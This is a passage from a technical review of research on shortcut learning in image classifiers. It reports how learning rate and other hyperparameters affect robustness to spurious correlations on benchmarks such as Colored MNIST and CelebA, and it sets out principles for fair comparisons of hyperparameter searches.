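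Larger learning rates generally made the networks more robust. On a version of Colored MNIST without label noise, accuracy across the learning rates tested ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% for a ResNet-18 and from 55.7% to 86.4% for a ResNet-50, but only from 72.7% to 76.1% for a small fully connected network. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained vision transformer ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

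Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings of a ResNet-18. Each Double MNIST image contains two digits, and the brighter one is the shortcut. Their version of MNIST-CIFAR has ten classes and 10% exceptions, so its features are not fully redundant. Focal loss emphasises examples the network has not yet fitted confidently, and ASAM favours network weights that still work well after small changes.

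| Setting varied (best accuracy in %) | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 46.2 | 96.6 |
| Momentum | 91.2 | 46.4 | 95.7 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 90.3 | 46.1 | 95.9 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 89.7 | 47.1 | 97.1 |
| Focal loss | 91.8 | 40.4 | 95.9 |
| ASAM | 91.0 | 34.1 | 95.8 |
| L2 penalty with a high learning rate | 94.3 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

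Every setting reached nearly the same accuracy at its best value, except focal loss and ASAM on MNIST-CIFAR. At their worst values, the first seven settings gave about 70%, 25% and 86% on the three datasets. A new penalty could therefore beat a poorly tuned network by 20 points on Colored MNIST and still do no more than a different learning rate or batch size would.

These figures are also the best results on correlation-breaking test data, so they too depend on perfect selection. But because robustness tended to rise with the learning rate, one could try the largest rate at which training remains stable, which can be found without shortcut labels. This rule is untested, though Barsbey and colleagues recommend large learning rates as a baseline for any new method.

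Their explanation starts early in training, when the network follows the shortcut and gets the exceptions wrong. Large steps quickly make its logits larger, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose 2.5% of the images are exceptions, with a margin of −1, and the rest have a margin of 1. The exceptions then supply 10% of the total cross-entropy. If the margins grow to −5 and 5, they supply 95%, and training then pushes the network strongly away from the shortcut. Across datasets, the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with test accuracy.

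Puli and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that large learning rates help by keeping margins from growing, as spectral decoupling does. If so, large rates should bring the average losses on matching images and on exceptions closer together. Barsbey and colleagues found that the two losses were closer with small rates. On Colored MNIST, the loss on matching images divided by the loss on exceptions was 0.0039 with a small rate and 0.0034 with a large one. On Double MNIST, the ratio was 0.0095 with a small rate and 0.0000074 with a large one. The difference on Colored MNIST is slight, but the difference on Double MNIST is hard to reconcile with equal margins.

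Barsbey and colleagues did not test spectral decoupling, input-gradient penalties or input dropout. Puli and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They also tuned the learning rate for plain training, and spectral decoupling still outperformed it, which suggests that the penalty helps beyond learning-rate tuning when shortcuts are imperfect. No similar comparison exists for input-gradient penalties or dropout.

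### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Plain training and the penalised method need the same total search budget, including the search over the settings they share. If plain training is run with 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, the penalised method should be run with 20 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and λ in total, not 20 for each value of λ. The search for plain training should extend to the largest learning rate that still works. If the penalty has separate settings for each class, plain training also needs a way to correct for class imbalance.

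Researchers must use the same selection data for both methods and should state whether those data break the correlation or include labels for the shortcut. Publishing test accuracy for every strength tried would show how much accuracy depends on the choice. A penalty that works for any λ between 0.001 and 0.1 is much easier to use than one that works only near 0.02.

The number of networks trained also matters. On BAR, the best of 64 plainly trained networks was more accurate than the average network trained with any of the size penalties, so comparing one method's best result with another's average could reverse their ranking. Repeating the entire search, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, shows how much of a gain depends on luck in choosing the settings.
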